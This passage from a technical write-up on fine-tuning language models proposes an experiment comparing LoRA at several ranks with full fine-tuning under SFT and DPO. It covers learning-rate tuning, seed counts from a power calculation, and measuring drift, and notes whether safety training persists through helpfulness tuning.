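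Someone who fine-tunes similar models with LoRA could reasonably expect safety training to survive a helpfulness stage like this one, though they should still test it. The study doesn't show whether more or less of it would survive if they trained every weight instead.

Running the same two stages on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning, would show whether persistence differs between the two methods, at least at that size. Full DPO on such a model, including the reference model, needs only about 27 GB of memory before activations, by the usual estimate of 16 bytes per trained parameter.

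### A design that would isolate the effects

A better experiment would start every run from the same SFT checkpoint and use preferences that labels don't already express. It could work as follows:

1. Train on the same prompts for the same number of passes. The SFT runs continue on the chosen responses, and the DPO runs use the complete pairs.
2. Run both objectives with full fine-tuning and with LoRA at ranks 1, 16 and 256, putting adapters on every matrix. This gives eight cells.
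3. Try the same number of learning rates in each cell, and select the best on validation data. If the best rate is the highest or lowest tried, extend the range. Keep $\beta$ the same for every parameterisation, because it is part of the objective.
4. Retrain each cell at its best rate with new seeds, and report results on test data that played no part in the selection.

Testing LoRA at several ranks helps to explain any gap between it and full fine-tuning. If the gap narrows as the rank rises, the smaller adapters probably lacked capacity. If the gap is the same at every rank, the cause is more likely to be optimisation.

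The number of seeds depends on the smallest interaction worth detecting. To have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of size $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, each cell needs about

$$n \approx \frac{31\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

seeds. If scores vary between seeds by 1 point, an interaction of 2 points requires about eight seeds per cell, and an interaction of 1 point about 31. With six learning rates and eight seeds, the design needs 48 runs for tuning and 64 for the final comparison. Researchers who want to claim that two methods are equivalent should also set a margin in advance, as *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* did.

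The experiment should measure both quality and drift, with drift measured by the KL divergence from the starting model and by scores on unrelated skills. Researchers should record quality and drift at every learning rate, because the rate with the highest quality may also cause unnecessary forgetting. They can then compare how much LoRA and full fine-tuning forget at the same quality, under each objective.
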